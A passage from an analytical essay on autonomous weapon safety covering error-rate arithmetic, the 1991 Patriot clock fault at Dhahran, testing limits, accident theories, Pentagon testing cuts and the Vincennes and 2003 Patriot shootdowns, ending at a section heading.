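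People misidentify targets too, and the same formulas apply to their errors. If human crews made five times as many errors per encounter as the weapons (again a hypothetical figure), they would wrongly attack about 90 ships over the same 180,000 encounters. Judged only by average error rates, the weapons would be the better choice. Scharre accepts that an autonomous weapon may fail less often than one under human control, but he objects that people tend to make different mistakes from one another, so thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same one at the same time.

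That is probably too generous to crews who have had the same training and look at the same displays, as Patriot crews did. But a crew that has shot down a friendly aircraft usually stops to find out why. The choice then depends on how much worse it is to lose 180 ships in one campaign than to lose them a few at a time over many campaigns, a difference that an average doesn't show. For a navy, the sudden loss could decide a war, or start one if the ships belonged to a neutral country.

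### What distance adds

The area a weapon can reach grows with the square of its range. *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (Kayser, 2021), a survey for the campaign Stop Killer Robots, gives a range of 20 kilometres for the Drone 40, a small munition that soldiers fire from a grenade launcher. The Mini Harpy, whose maker also advertises a fully autonomous mode, has a range of 100 kilometres. The Drone 40 can therefore reach an area of about 1,250 square kilometres, and the Mini Harpy about 31,000.

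A weapon encounters only some of what is within its range, however. The Mini Harpy can fly for two hours and loiters at 55 to 85 knots. At 70 knots it covers about 260 kilometres in that time. If its camera saw a strip 2 kilometres wide (a hypothetical figure), it would search some 520 square kilometres, less than 2% of the area within its range. Allowing it to roam more widely would therefore not add many encounters by itself, but it would make those encounters harder for the operator to predict. If a weapon's sensor picks up radar transmissions from far away, a wider permitted area can also increase the number of transmitters it encounters.

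More varied surroundings can raise p as well. Suppose 10 of the 50 daily encounters move from the shipping lane to a fishing ground, where the boats resemble the target more closely and p is 1 in 500. The expected number of errors per day rises nearly fivefold, from 0.005 to 0.024, although n has not changed. All of these figures are hypothetical, but Aegis crews rewrite their doctrine for each region because of this effect.

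Variety is greatest on land. Kayser notes that militaries first used automatic targeting mostly at sea and in the air, with the exception of landmines, which caused severe humanitarian problems. Loitering munitions now create similar uncertainty about when and where targets on land will be attacked, and Kayser reports that many therefore require an operator to approve each strike.

Information also gets older while the weapon is travelling, and a Mini Harpy flying at 70 knots needs about 46 minutes to reach the edge of its range. In a report with the ICRC, SIPRI (2020) counts an attack as starting when someone activates the weapon, because from then on anything in the area that fits its target description is in danger. Hours, weeks or even months may pass before it strikes. SIPRI expects longer delays and wider areas to make the consequences less predictable in general, though how much depends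 on the weapon and the place, and a month in deep water with no traffic matters less than an hour in a town.

Finally, distance can slow correction. SIPRI gives delays from milliseconds to minutes between an operator's decision and the weapon's response. With a two-minute delay, a hypothetical weapon that attacks every 30 seconds could attack about four more times after the operator decides to stop it. The operator also has to notice the error first, which is harder from a video feed than from the deck of a ship. Scharre adds that distant operators can't physically disable a weapon as people beside it can, so they depend on its software and communications, which may be part of what has failed. A roaming weapon that no longer responds to commands causes trouble even if it never fires, because everyone has to keep out of its way. Scharre credits John Borrie, a researcher at UNIDIR, with comparing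 this to laying a minefield by accident.

### Cutting exposure and what it costs

Even if p is hard to measure and harder to reduce, militaries can reduce n, and to some extent they already do. The ICRC reports that militaries use most autonomous weapons only where civilians are absent or kept out by barriers, that many of these weapons are stationary, and that people supervise almost all of them in real time. Militaries have used mines with far fewer restrictions.

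These habits may not last. Kayser reports that smaller parts and longer-lasting batteries have allowed weapons to operate for longer and over wider areas. The Seagull, an uncrewed Israeli boat that can carry torpedoes, can stay out for more than four days, although people control its weapons remotely. The ICRC (2026) wants a new treaty to restrict the duration, area and scale of use.

The simplest way to reduce exposure is to limit how long the weapons stay active. In the hypothetical shipping lane, cutting the time from 180 days to 30 reduces the expected number of errors across the 20 weapons from 18 to 3. It also reduces the chance that conditions will change while the weapons are active. But a minefield that deactivates after a month has to be laid again, perhaps under fire, or the enemy can wait until it is safe to cross. A short limit is an even greater drawback for loitering munitions,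 because they are designed to wait for targets. The Mini Harpy's maker advertises it for use against targets that appear for only a few seconds at a time, and such a target may not appear during a ten-minute flight.

Limiting the search area works best when the user knows roughly where the enemy is, but in that case a HARM may be enough and there is less need for a Harpy. A Harpy confined to a small search area loses some of its advantage over a HARM, and an enemy who works out where that area is can move a radar outside it.

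Users can also keep harmless traffic out of the area. SIPRI suggests that the military announce and enforce exclusion zones at sea and in the air. After the Patriot losses, the Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. Such a corridor removes thousands of encounters at once if crews hold fire inside it, but it also makes the aircraft's route more predictable and gives an enemy a place to hide. Enforcing an exclusion zone takes military ships and aircraft, and civilian vessels whose crews never hear the warning may still enter.

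Limiting a weapon to certain hours or seasons is useful where harmless traffic keeps to a timetable. Suppose that 90% of harmless vessels pass between 6 in the morning and 10 at night, while enemy ships pass evenly around the clock. A weapon that switches off during those 16 hours avoids 90% of its harmless encounters but also misses two-thirds of its targets. In the earlier hypothetical case of 1,000 contacts, this reduces wrong attacks from 9.9 to about 1 and correct attacks from 9.5 to about 3, so the share of attacks that are wrong falls from 51% to about 24%. The same approach could keep a minefield inactive during a fishing season. The benefit depends on keeping the schedule secret, because an enemy who discovers it will sail while the weapon is off, but civilians would be safer if they knew it.

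A limit on the number of attacks is useful mainly against common-cause failure. Limiting each of the 20 weapons in the shipping lane to four shots in 180 days would hardly matter if errors were independent, because few weapons would make more than four errors. With the shared flaw, the limit would cut the expected number of wrongful engagements from about 180 to at most 80. Requiring a person's permission after every fourth shot would have a similar effect and would let a weapon continue if it was working properly.

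If an attacking drone has to wait for permission after a set number of shots, it may only lose some time and miss some targets. A ship's missile defence is harder to limit in this way. If ten missiles approach and the system stops after four shots to wait for permission, the ship may be lost because of the delay. The crew can instead reserve automatic firing for the minutes when an attack is likely.

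## Software faults, testing limits and theories of accidents

Limits on a weapon's operating time, area and number of shots reduce errors only if its software behaves as its users expect. On February 25, 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, a software fault caused an American Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, to fail to engage an Iraqi Scud missile. The Scud hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. It wounded another 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*.

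Patriot is a land-based system closely similar to Aegis. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, its computer classifies them, and its crew can approve each launch or let the system fire by itself. At Dhahran the harm came from a failure to fire, but a similar fault could cause a wrongful engagement by making a weapon misjudge the position of something harmless.

### The clock at Dhahran

*Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, traces the failure to how the battery's computer handled time. The computer's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, so after an hour the count stood at 36,000. To predict where a missile would be next, the computer had to convert the count into seconds by multiplying it by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 never ends, as 1/3 never ends in decimal. The computer, a 1970s design, could hold only 24 bits of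 a number at a time, so it cut the fraction short.

GAO's figures imply an error of about 0.0000000954 seconds per tick, which is what results from cutting binary 0.1 after 23 places. The error always went the same way, so it built up instead of averaging out. After 100 hours the clock had ticked 3.6 million times, and the total error was

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

Once the radar had detected something that moved like a Scud, the computer calculated a "range gate", the small region where the object should appear next, and ignored everything outside it. If the object appeared inside the gate, the computer confirmed it as a Scud and could engage it. Because the missile flew at five times the speed of sound, a clock error of a third of a second was enough to move the gate away from it.

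| Hours since last restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

The first three columns of the table come from GAO. The last column extrapolates from a measurement by Israeli crews, who found that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Patriot lost track of a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50%, because the missile was then outside the gate. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, about five times as long as the gate takes to shift that far.

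GAO's explanation leaves out a step. For the gate to move by the full 687 metres, the computer must in effect have compared a slow time with an accurate one, because if it had subtracted one slow time from another, the two errors would have almost cancelled.

Shorter runs did not reveal the fault because after an hour the gate was only 7 metres off, out of a width of roughly 275, and a test crew would have recorded a success. Repeating one-hour tests would not have helped, since every restart set the clock back to zero. A system's reliability is defined for a stated time under stated conditions, and the Army had changed both. Patriot's designers had expected it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and to move every few hours to avoid detection. In the Gulf, the Army put batteries in fixed positions and left them on, against targets more than twice as fast.

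People found the fault before the attack. American commanders had portable data recorders but did not use them, fearing that they might shut the system down. Israeli commanders used theirs, and on February 11 their data reached the Patriot Project Office in Alabama. Officials there confirmed the loss of accuracy and released corrected software on February 16. But they assumed that nobody ran a battery for very long, so they never did the calculation (8 hours × 50/20) that gives the 20-hour limit. On February 21 they warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number. The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack, a delay that officials blamed on the difficulty of arranging wartime transport. Until then, restarting the battery every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds each time, would have kept the error harmless.

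The fault could also have caused a common-cause failure, because a second Patriot with the same software would have been useless as a backup if its crew had left it on for as long.

### What clean tests can prove

Suppose a weapon passes n tests without a failure. Its failure rate p may still be above zero, because a weapon that fails rarely can have a lucky run. The chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

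(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons, who may treat a short series of operations without a disaster as proof of safety. The rule works well when n is above 30.

Thirty clean tests therefore rule out only failure rates above about 10%, and 300 rule out rates above 1%. Showing that a weapon wrongly attacks fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmless objects takes about 30,000 clean trials. That limit would still be too lax for the hypothetical shipping lane, where 20 weapons met 180,000 harmless ships in six months. The navy would need 540,000 clean trials to be confident that the weapons would make fewer than one error on average in those six months.

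A reliable weapon can also fail such a test. If its true error rate were 1 in 100,000, ten times better than required, it would have about a 26% chance of making at least one error in 30,000 trials. After one error, the testers would need about 47,000 trials in all to support the same claim.

Militaries don't fire 30,000 missiles to test a single design, so most trials have to be simulations. Simulations are cheap, but they include only what programmers put into them. GAO's *Software Challenges in Mission-Critical DOD Systems* found that defence programmes had tested software against inaccurate models and had sometimes failed to test the whole system together.

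The rule also holds only if the trials are independent and representative of the conditions in which the weapon will operate. A thousand one-hour runs of the Patriot without a failure would have correctly put its failure rate in one-hour runs below 0.3%, but that figure would not have applied to the much longer run that led to the failure at Dhahran.

Aegis had a similar problem in the 1980s. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of software in military accidents, describes a GAO review of the Navy's tests of the system. The mock attacks came from a predictable area, and crews could tell when an attack was about to start because other aircraft left the range. The tests therefore measured how well crews performed when they roughly knew what was coming. The Navy also tested a different version of Aegis from the one on ships at sea.

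War makes it still harder to test under representative conditions. Testers sample from the situations they can think of, but an enemy looks for the one the weapon handles worst and then repeats it. A weapon that errs in 1 situation out of 10,000 may err almost every time against an enemy who has found that situation. Scharre calls this tactic behavioural hacking. The enemy needs to know how the weapon responds but doesn't need access to its computer. Fixed rules are predictable, which makes them easy to inspect but also easier to exploit in this way.

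Each side also hides its systems from the other, so their automated weapons may interact for the first time in combat. Scharre compares this with the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% within minutes. Competing firms' trading programs, which nobody had tested together, at least made the fall worse. Regulators later added rules that halt trading when prices drop too fast, but nobody can impose a similar halt in a war.

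Weather and light can combine in ways that no tester would think to try. In September 1983, Soviet satellites registered sunlight reflected off clouds as the launch of five American nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real first strike would involve far more missiles and reported a malfunction.

Strictly speaking, a software update creates a new system, so earlier trials without failures no longer count. The Army changed Patriot's software six times during the Gulf conflict. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy requires testers to check that critical safety features still work after any change. When most of the code is the same, it is reasonable to give earlier trials some weight, though how much depends on an engineer's judgement of what the change could affect. Refusing updates would also be unsafe, since the soldiers at Dhahran died because Patriot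 had not received one.

The 3/n rule is pessimistic in one respect, because it uses only the results of trials. Engineers who can read the program may learn things that would take thousands of trials to discover. A short calculation would have revealed Patriot's 20-hour limit without anyone firing a missile, provided that someone had thought to check how the error grew.

When neither tests nor analysis can establish a failure rate, people estimate it, and their estimates vary with their jobs. Scharre cites the physicist Richard Feynman's inquiry into the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while its managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. It lost a second shuttle, Columbia,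 fewer than 100 missions after Challenger.

### Normal accidents

Since tests cannot rule out rare failures, much depends on where those failures come from. The sociologist Charles Perrow gave an influential answer in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In any large system, parts fail and people make mistakes from time to time.
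2. If the system is complex, apparently unrelated parts affect each other, and nobody can list in advance all the ways in which small failures might combine.
3. If it is also tightly coupled, one failure leads to the next before anyone can work out what is going on.
4. Tight coupling calls for central control, while complexity calls for people on the spot who are free to improvise. An organisation cannot fully provide both.
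5. Complex and tightly coupled systems will therefore have serious accidents sooner or later, however well people run them.

"Normal" here means built into the system, not frequent. At Three Mile Island in 1979, moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut down two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown this. Then a pressure-relief valve opened as it should but stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds, and several of the parts that failed were there for safety. The operators, facing some 2,000 alarms, took eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the stuck one.

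UNIDIR expects at least some autonomous weapons to be complex and tightly coupled, or to be part of larger systems that are. Aegis fits this description when automatic firing is on and a missile is 36 seconds away. Scharre applies the theory to Patriot's shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003, and argues that requiring a person to approve each target loosens the coupling, because one error no longer leads directly to the next.

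Perrow's theory of accidents concerns complex, tightly coupled systems, so it does not fit sea mines. A mine has few parts, and a fault in one does not spread to its neighbours. Even a weapon this crude can kill the wrong people, but when a mine sinks a ferry, its target description usually explains the accident well enough without the theory.

The weak point of the argument is that it gives no time frame for accidents beyond "sooner or later". Scharre accepts that nobody can accurately predict their rate, so the theory is compatible with one a year or one in a thousand years, and a long safe record cannot refute it. Almost any modern system also looks complex once investigators have examined an accident in detail. Perrow's practical advice is easier to use. He recommends weighing the worst harm a system could cause against the cost of the alternatives, and giving up or redesigning systems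 that fail the comparison.

### High-reliability organisations

Some dangerous systems have very few accidents. Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues, partly in reply to Perrow, studied how people run nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and the electricity grid. They assume that odd readings, small faults and near misses often precede serious accidents, and that an organisation can train its members to notice and report them. They also reject Perrow's fourth premise, arguing that authority can pass to whoever knows most about a problem during an emergency and return to the usual chain of command afterwards. If they are right, good organisations can keep accidents rare even with complex and tightly coupled technology.

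Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, lists the practices these organisations share. They study every known failure and near miss, and treat a long period without any as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. They hire people with different backgrounds who will challenge the obvious explanation of an event. A small group always keeps track of what the system is doing and why, teams practise improvising, and anyone may raise an alarm and halt operations.

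The best figures come from the US Navy, which lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. After USS Thresher sank in 1963, the Navy introduced the SUBSAFE programme, which checks design, materials, construction and testing. By 2003, when an admiral gave these figures to Congress, it had lost only one more submarine, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. At the old rate it would have lost about 13. The improvement is too large to be luck, though better submarines may account for part of it.

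Aegis is the favourable example among automated weapons. Dietterich, citing Scharre's *Army of None*, reports that the Navy adopted high-reliability practices on Aegis cruisers after USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The crews' careful routines for drafting, testing and activating doctrine are examples of such practices.

It is harder to say how much the routines have improved safety. Crews may sail for months with no doctrine active, which is prudent but means that Aegis has had few chances to attack something harmless by itself. By the 3/n rule, even a clean record over so few chances would be weak evidence of safety. The record is also not clean, because an Aegis cruiser shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea in December 2024 and the Navy has since had to repair Aegis software.

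Scharre doubts that the model can spread far. Submariners are a small, unusual community even within the US Navy, and Russian submarines have a much higher accident rate. Every military that buys autonomous weapons would have to reach the same standard and maintain it in wartime. Ding adds that researchers often studied operations, such as carrier flights outside combat, in which safety did not have to compete with other goals. The theory also depends on having people around the machine, but once a navy has laid a mine, no crew is there to notice an odd reading or call a halt.

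### Flaws that begin in procurement

Ding thinks that both theories start too late, because they concentrate on how militaries run systems they already have. According to one study of military aviation accidents, 70% to 90% of safety-relevant decisions come at the concept stage, before anyone has built anything. For software, militaries usually leave much of the work after that to contractors, who follow the waterfall model. They settle the requirements, then design, write, test and deliver the program in that order. The people who will use it have little say until near the end, when changes to the basic design are slow and expensive.

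Ding argues that this leads to accidents in several ways. Displays and controls may confuse users under stress. Developers may never learn how crews will really operate the system, so they miss hazards a user could have pointed out. Even when testers find a hazard, the military may field the system anyway. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, recalls an early control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army had already spent the money, and soldiers had to use the panel.

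Ding tested the theory on cases that other writers had attributed to complexity or poor training. The strongest evidence for it would be a hazard that people already knew about, that arose during development and that more training could not have fixed.

For the Vincennes case, Ding interviewed an engineer at RCA, the main Aegis contractor, who had argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for a display showing how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. The Navy's 153-page official report on the shootdown never mentions RCA. In the Patriot case, training exercises had revealed the weakness in identifying friendly aircraft years before 2003, but no one fixed it. Ding concedes that one of the two Patriot shootdowns, that of the American F/A-18, fits Perrow's theory better, because nearby radars had interacted to create a false missile track.

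The third case is a ship collision that involved no weapon. In August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned suddenly into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The ship's new navigation system had touch screens instead of mechanical throttles, and its backup mode let crew at different stations take over the steering. The Navy had not consulted its own experts on control design. Crews it surveyed after the collision overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

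Exhaustion and poor training also contributed to the McCain collision, as high-reliability theory would suggest. But that theory treats experienced crews' ability to work around procedures as an advantage. The McCain's captain worked around them by habitually using the backup mode, because the normal one was hard to understand, and this removed safeguards that might have prevented the accident.

Ding's fourth case is a success. During the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, the US Air Force planned flights with software from its development unit Kessel Run, which builds programs in short cycles with constant feedback from users. The operation flew out more than 120,000 people, and the software began to fail under the load. Within 12 hours, the developers had made several repairs with help from the staff using it.

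One success is weak evidence, as Ding partly admits. The Kabul software was used in a single 17-day operation, and an error would most likely have sent an aircraft to the wrong airport, not killed anyone. All the cases are American. A more serious problem is that most US military software of the period was developed under the waterfall model, including software that caused no known accident, so it is not very surprising to find that model behind three accidents. A stronger test would compare accident rates across many systems developed in different ways.

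The frequent updates Ding recommends let developers repair faults quickly, but each one weakens the statistical evidence from earlier trials. Some Pentagon project managers defend the waterfall model, arguing that fixed requirements make software safer. Ding rejects this, though he accepts that continuous updating may not suit systems such as nuclear command and control.

Dhahran is useful for comparing the three theories. Perrow's theory explains little of the failure, since one arithmetical fault caused it and specialists had known about the fault for two weeks. Ding uses Dhahran to illustrate his own theory, arguing that the Army gave the correction low priority because developers did not understand how soldiers used Patriot. That is partly right, but soldiers whom the designers consulted in the 1970s would probably have agreed that a battery would move every few hours, because nobody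 was then planning to defend Saudi bases against Scuds.

Ding also holds that a better organisation could not have prevented the deaths, but GAO's account is evidence against this. The Army could have used its data recorders, calculated the 20-hour limit or told crews to restart every few hours. An organisation that took small anomalies seriously would probably have done at least one of these. The procurement theory better explains how faults get into a weapon, while the high-reliability theory better explains why a known fault stays dangerous. Both matter for a weapon like Aegis, but with a mine almost everything depends on what its makers and the people who lay it decide beforehand.

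### Safety reviews and cuts to testing

Before American forces can use a new weapon, it has to pass several reviews. *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (Hall, 2017), written by an analyst on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, describes the process. The service that wants the weapon first states which functions will be autonomous and judges whether the benefit justifies the risk. Officials check the planned use against policy and national and international law. Any munition that more than one service might use in joint operations also needs a joint safety review, which covers storage, handling and transport as well as use. Military lawyers review the purchase separately.

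Engineers verify software by checking that it meets its written requirements, and validate it by checking that it does what its users need. Patriot's old software could have passed verification against requirements for a battery that moved every few hours and still have failed validation for one that stayed at Dhahran for days. Hall wanted the initial safety assurance finished before full engineering development begins. At that stage engineers can still change a bad concept, but they cannot find a rounding error because the code has not been written.

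One way to find such errors is operational testing, in which troops use the weapon in conditions as close to combat as testers can manage. The services run these tests, and an independent Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees them. In 1986 Congress also made the office responsible for live-fire testing, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley armoured vehicle.

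In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's testing office. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) quotes a memo in which he called some of its work redundant and said it slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. The authorised civilian posts in a table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) total 89 in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. Naval warfare posts fell from 15 to 6, then rose to 8. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), which covers the same audit, gives a higher starting figure of 126. It also reports that the office closed two directorates, one whose work included missile defence and one for emerging technologies.

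GAO counted 265 programmes under the office's oversight in fiscal 2024 and 173 a year later. The drop overstates the loss of oversight, because some programmes had finished testing or merged and the Pentagon had cancelled others. The remaining staff told GAO that they each had more programmes to watch, including some outside their expertise, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults, though GAO reported no confirmed case. The office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on a faster purchasing route, which staff feared the services might use to avoid required tests.

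Hegseth openly acknowledged the trade-off in November 2025, telling an audience that "we mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." His reasoning has some merit, because troops who wait years for a better weapon may die for lack of it. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former officials accepted that the cuts could speed up delivery, but at the risk of losing independent oversight. A faster route could bring soldiers into development earlier, as Ding recommends, or it could simply remove the last people in a position to object.

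The public can also see fewer of the results. In August 2026, two members of Congress demanded to know why the office had taken its public reports offline, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Readers now need a Defense Department access card, although the law requires the office to publish its annual reports online. An official said foreign adversaries could use AI to compile profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. That worry is reasonable, since a list of a weapon's faults would help anyone trying to exploit them. But openness is useful too. GAO's public reports describe in detail how Patriot's clock went wrong and how predictable the Aegis tests had been.

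## What human supervisors can and cannot catch

Testing cannot find every rare fault in a weapon, so militaries also rely on people to notice and stop a weapon that is about to attack the wrong target. Nobody can do this for a mine once a crew has laid it, and a drone's operators can do it only while their radio link works. Supervision should work best on Aegis and Patriot, whose crews sit at the controls.

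A crew can catch an automated weapon's error only if it has enough time to act and correct information, including information about which of its own instruments are broken. Crew members must also understand how the weapon reaches its decisions, or they won't know which ones to doubt. And they must be ready to overrule it, which is hard if they were trained to believe it is always right.

A sea-skimming missile reaches an Aegis ship about 83 seconds after it appears, or 36 if it is supersonic, but the crew cannot spend all of that time deciding whether to fire. As a hypothetical example, suppose the system needs 10 seconds to establish a track, and the interceptor averages 900 metres per second and must hit the missile at least 5 kilometres from the ship. The crew would then have about 51 seconds to decide about the slower missile and about 13 for the faster one. Thirteen seconds is enough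 time to press a button but hardly enough to investigate a doubtful identification.

### Automation bias and situational awareness

Automation bias is the tendency to favour what an automated system indicates over other evidence. An operator with this bias may follow a wrong recommendation despite good reasons to reject it, or may overlook a danger because no alarm has sounded. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) uses the related term "automation misuse" for unwarranted trust in and reliance on automation.

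Some of this trust is reasonable. The weapon in the hypothetical shipping lane spared 9,999 of every 10,000 harmless ships. At 50 ships a day, someone watching it would wait 200 days on average to see a mistake, and by then would have had good reason to stop checking. But a supervisor is there for the moments when the weapon is about to attack, and what matters then is the share of attacks that are wrong. In the earlier example where real targets were rare, the weapon classified 99% of contacts correctly, yet 51% of its attacks were wrong, so a supervisor who relied on the 99% figure and approved every attack would be wrong about half the time.

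Situational awareness means knowing what is nearby, what it means and what will probably happen next. Automation can weaken it by leaving people with little to do. After the Patriot losses of 2003, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described the problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley reports that operators who mostly monitor a system are slower to notice abnormal events and to take over.

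A crew can also lose situational awareness when it is too busy, and without trusting its computer too much. This happened on USS Vincennes.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On July 3, 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. About seven minutes later, the Vincennes shot the airliner down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

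Aegis had tracked the aircraft correctly. The Navy's investigation compared the ship's data recordings with what the crew remembered. The recordings show an aircraft climbing steadily to about 12,000 feet at about 380 knots and sending the kind of IFF reply that airliners send. Members of the crew believed it was an F-14 fighter descending towards them and speeding up. Shortly before the launch, one of them reported it below 8,000 feet at about 450 knots.

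The crew's belief that flight 655 was an F-14 seems to have begun with an IFF reading. An operator had pointed the IFF equipment at Bandar Abbas and left it there as the airliner flew away. Investigators thought the operator had probably picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground. The crew also checked a timetable of civilian flights but did not find flight 655, which had left 27 minutes late.

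A reused track number may explain why the crew of the Vincennes thought the airliner was descending. Aegis numbers every object it follows, and ships share their tracks over a data link so that they can all use the same number. The Vincennes first tracked the airliner as 4474, while a nearby frigate, USS Sides, tracked it as 4131. Once the computers had matched the two tracks, they kept 4131, and 4474 later went to a distant American aircraft that was descending. Analysts have since suggested that when the captain, Will Rogers, asked what 4474 was doing, someone looked up the number and reported the American aircraft's descent.

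The number swap is unproven as an explanation, and it would not account for why the crew mistook the aircraft for an F-14. The Navy's investigators put more weight on stress and expectation. They believed that crew members who already expected an attack misread the data to fit it, which they called "scenario fulfilment". The two explanations are compatible, since a crew that expected a diving fighter would have had little reason to question a report of one.

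The displays made the error harder to catch. The large screens showed an aircraft's position and heading, but not its altitude. Aegis also lacked the climb-rate display that the RCA engineer had wanted in the 1970s, so to learn whether an aircraft was climbing, someone had to read its altitude from a small display, wait, and compare it with a second reading. Meanwhile the ship was firing at boats and turning hard at high speed. Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

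Waiting also looked dangerous, because in May 1987 an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark in the Gulf with two missiles and killed 37 sailors after the crew failed to defend the ship. But the captain of the Sides, who was tracking the same airliner and was not fighting gunboats, judged that it was no threat.

Aegis did not fire by itself when the Vincennes shot down the airliner, and its altitude data was right. The crew would have done better to believe the data, so it is nearly backwards to treat the case as one of excessive trust in a computer, as some writers do. An instruction to read out the altitude twice, ten seconds apart, might have saved the airliner, while a general instruction to be sceptical of the machine would not have.

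### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot crews in Iraq made the opposite mistake, accepting identifications that were wrong.

In March 2003, a Patriot battery's software classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile. The battery shot it down under the self-defence rules of engagement, killing both airmen. A British Ministry of Defence inquiry found that the software's criteria for identifying such missiles were very broad and had not been adjusted to the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification friend or foe system had probably failed. The battery also lacked its full communications, so its crew could not easily check what they saw against information from other units.

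The crew had about a minute to decide. According to the inquiry, if they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and Patriot would probably have reclassified it. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

The second shootdown, of an American F/A-18 in early April, happened despite a safeguard that commanders had added after the first. According to Hawley, they left Patriot in automatic mode, in which it fires unless a person stops it, but kept the launchers on standby so that it could not fire before people had taken a second look. Then radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director, an officer supervising several batteries, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer wanted only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher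 fired as soon as it was ready.

The interceptor flew towards a missile that did not exist. Near the end of its flight, it switched on its own seeker, found the F/A-18 and killed the pilot. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley argued that this was unfair because the board had judged the evidence with hindsight and the crews in both cases had done what the Army had trained them to do.

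Hawley traces Patriot's automatic mode back to Safeguard, a 1970s system built to intercept Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, almost any risk of a mistaken launch would have seemed acceptable. Patriot operates much lower, among friendly aircraft, where its rules were too "brittle", meaning they handled unusual or ambiguous cases badly. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, its guidance was not to use the automatic mode.

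That changed in 1991, because Scuds flew too fast for people to manage each engagement by hand. Crews reported several near misses with friendly aircraft, but Patriot shot none down. In Hawley's account, the Army left the war complacent and began to trust the automatic mode too much. Hawley warned of this danger in a 1992 paper, but the warning had no effect. The Army then shortened training and put less experienced people in the crews. Training consisted largely of rote drills, so operators could carry out a standard engagement but had little practice in recognising an unusual one.

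American policy required "positive human control" of such weapons throughout this time. Hawley says that nobody had clearly defined the phrase, and that in practice it could mean little more than "a warm body at the system's control station." Hawley argues that if the crew lacks the training to challenge the system, the weapon is in effect fully automated, whatever the rules call it.

Hawley's judgment of the accidents calls for some caution because he had predicted them. However, a senior technical specialist on the Army's investigation read his old paper and told him that it had predicted everything that happened. It is harder to say how much difference better training would have made. It would probably have made the crew that shot down the Tornado more willing to wait, but they would still have had poor communications, an aircraft that did not identify itself, and about a minute to decide.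 In the F/A-18 case, the tactical director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it in the rush. A prominent mode indicator, or a separate order for "prepare but do not fire", might have prevented the loss more cheaply than months of training.

The Army added checks to the chain of command and used incidents like those of 2003 to teach trainees to question the system's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley reported that training was not substantially longer and that the Army still moved operators to other jobs before they became proficient. Similar errors were still occurring in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script.

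### USS Gettysburg, 2024

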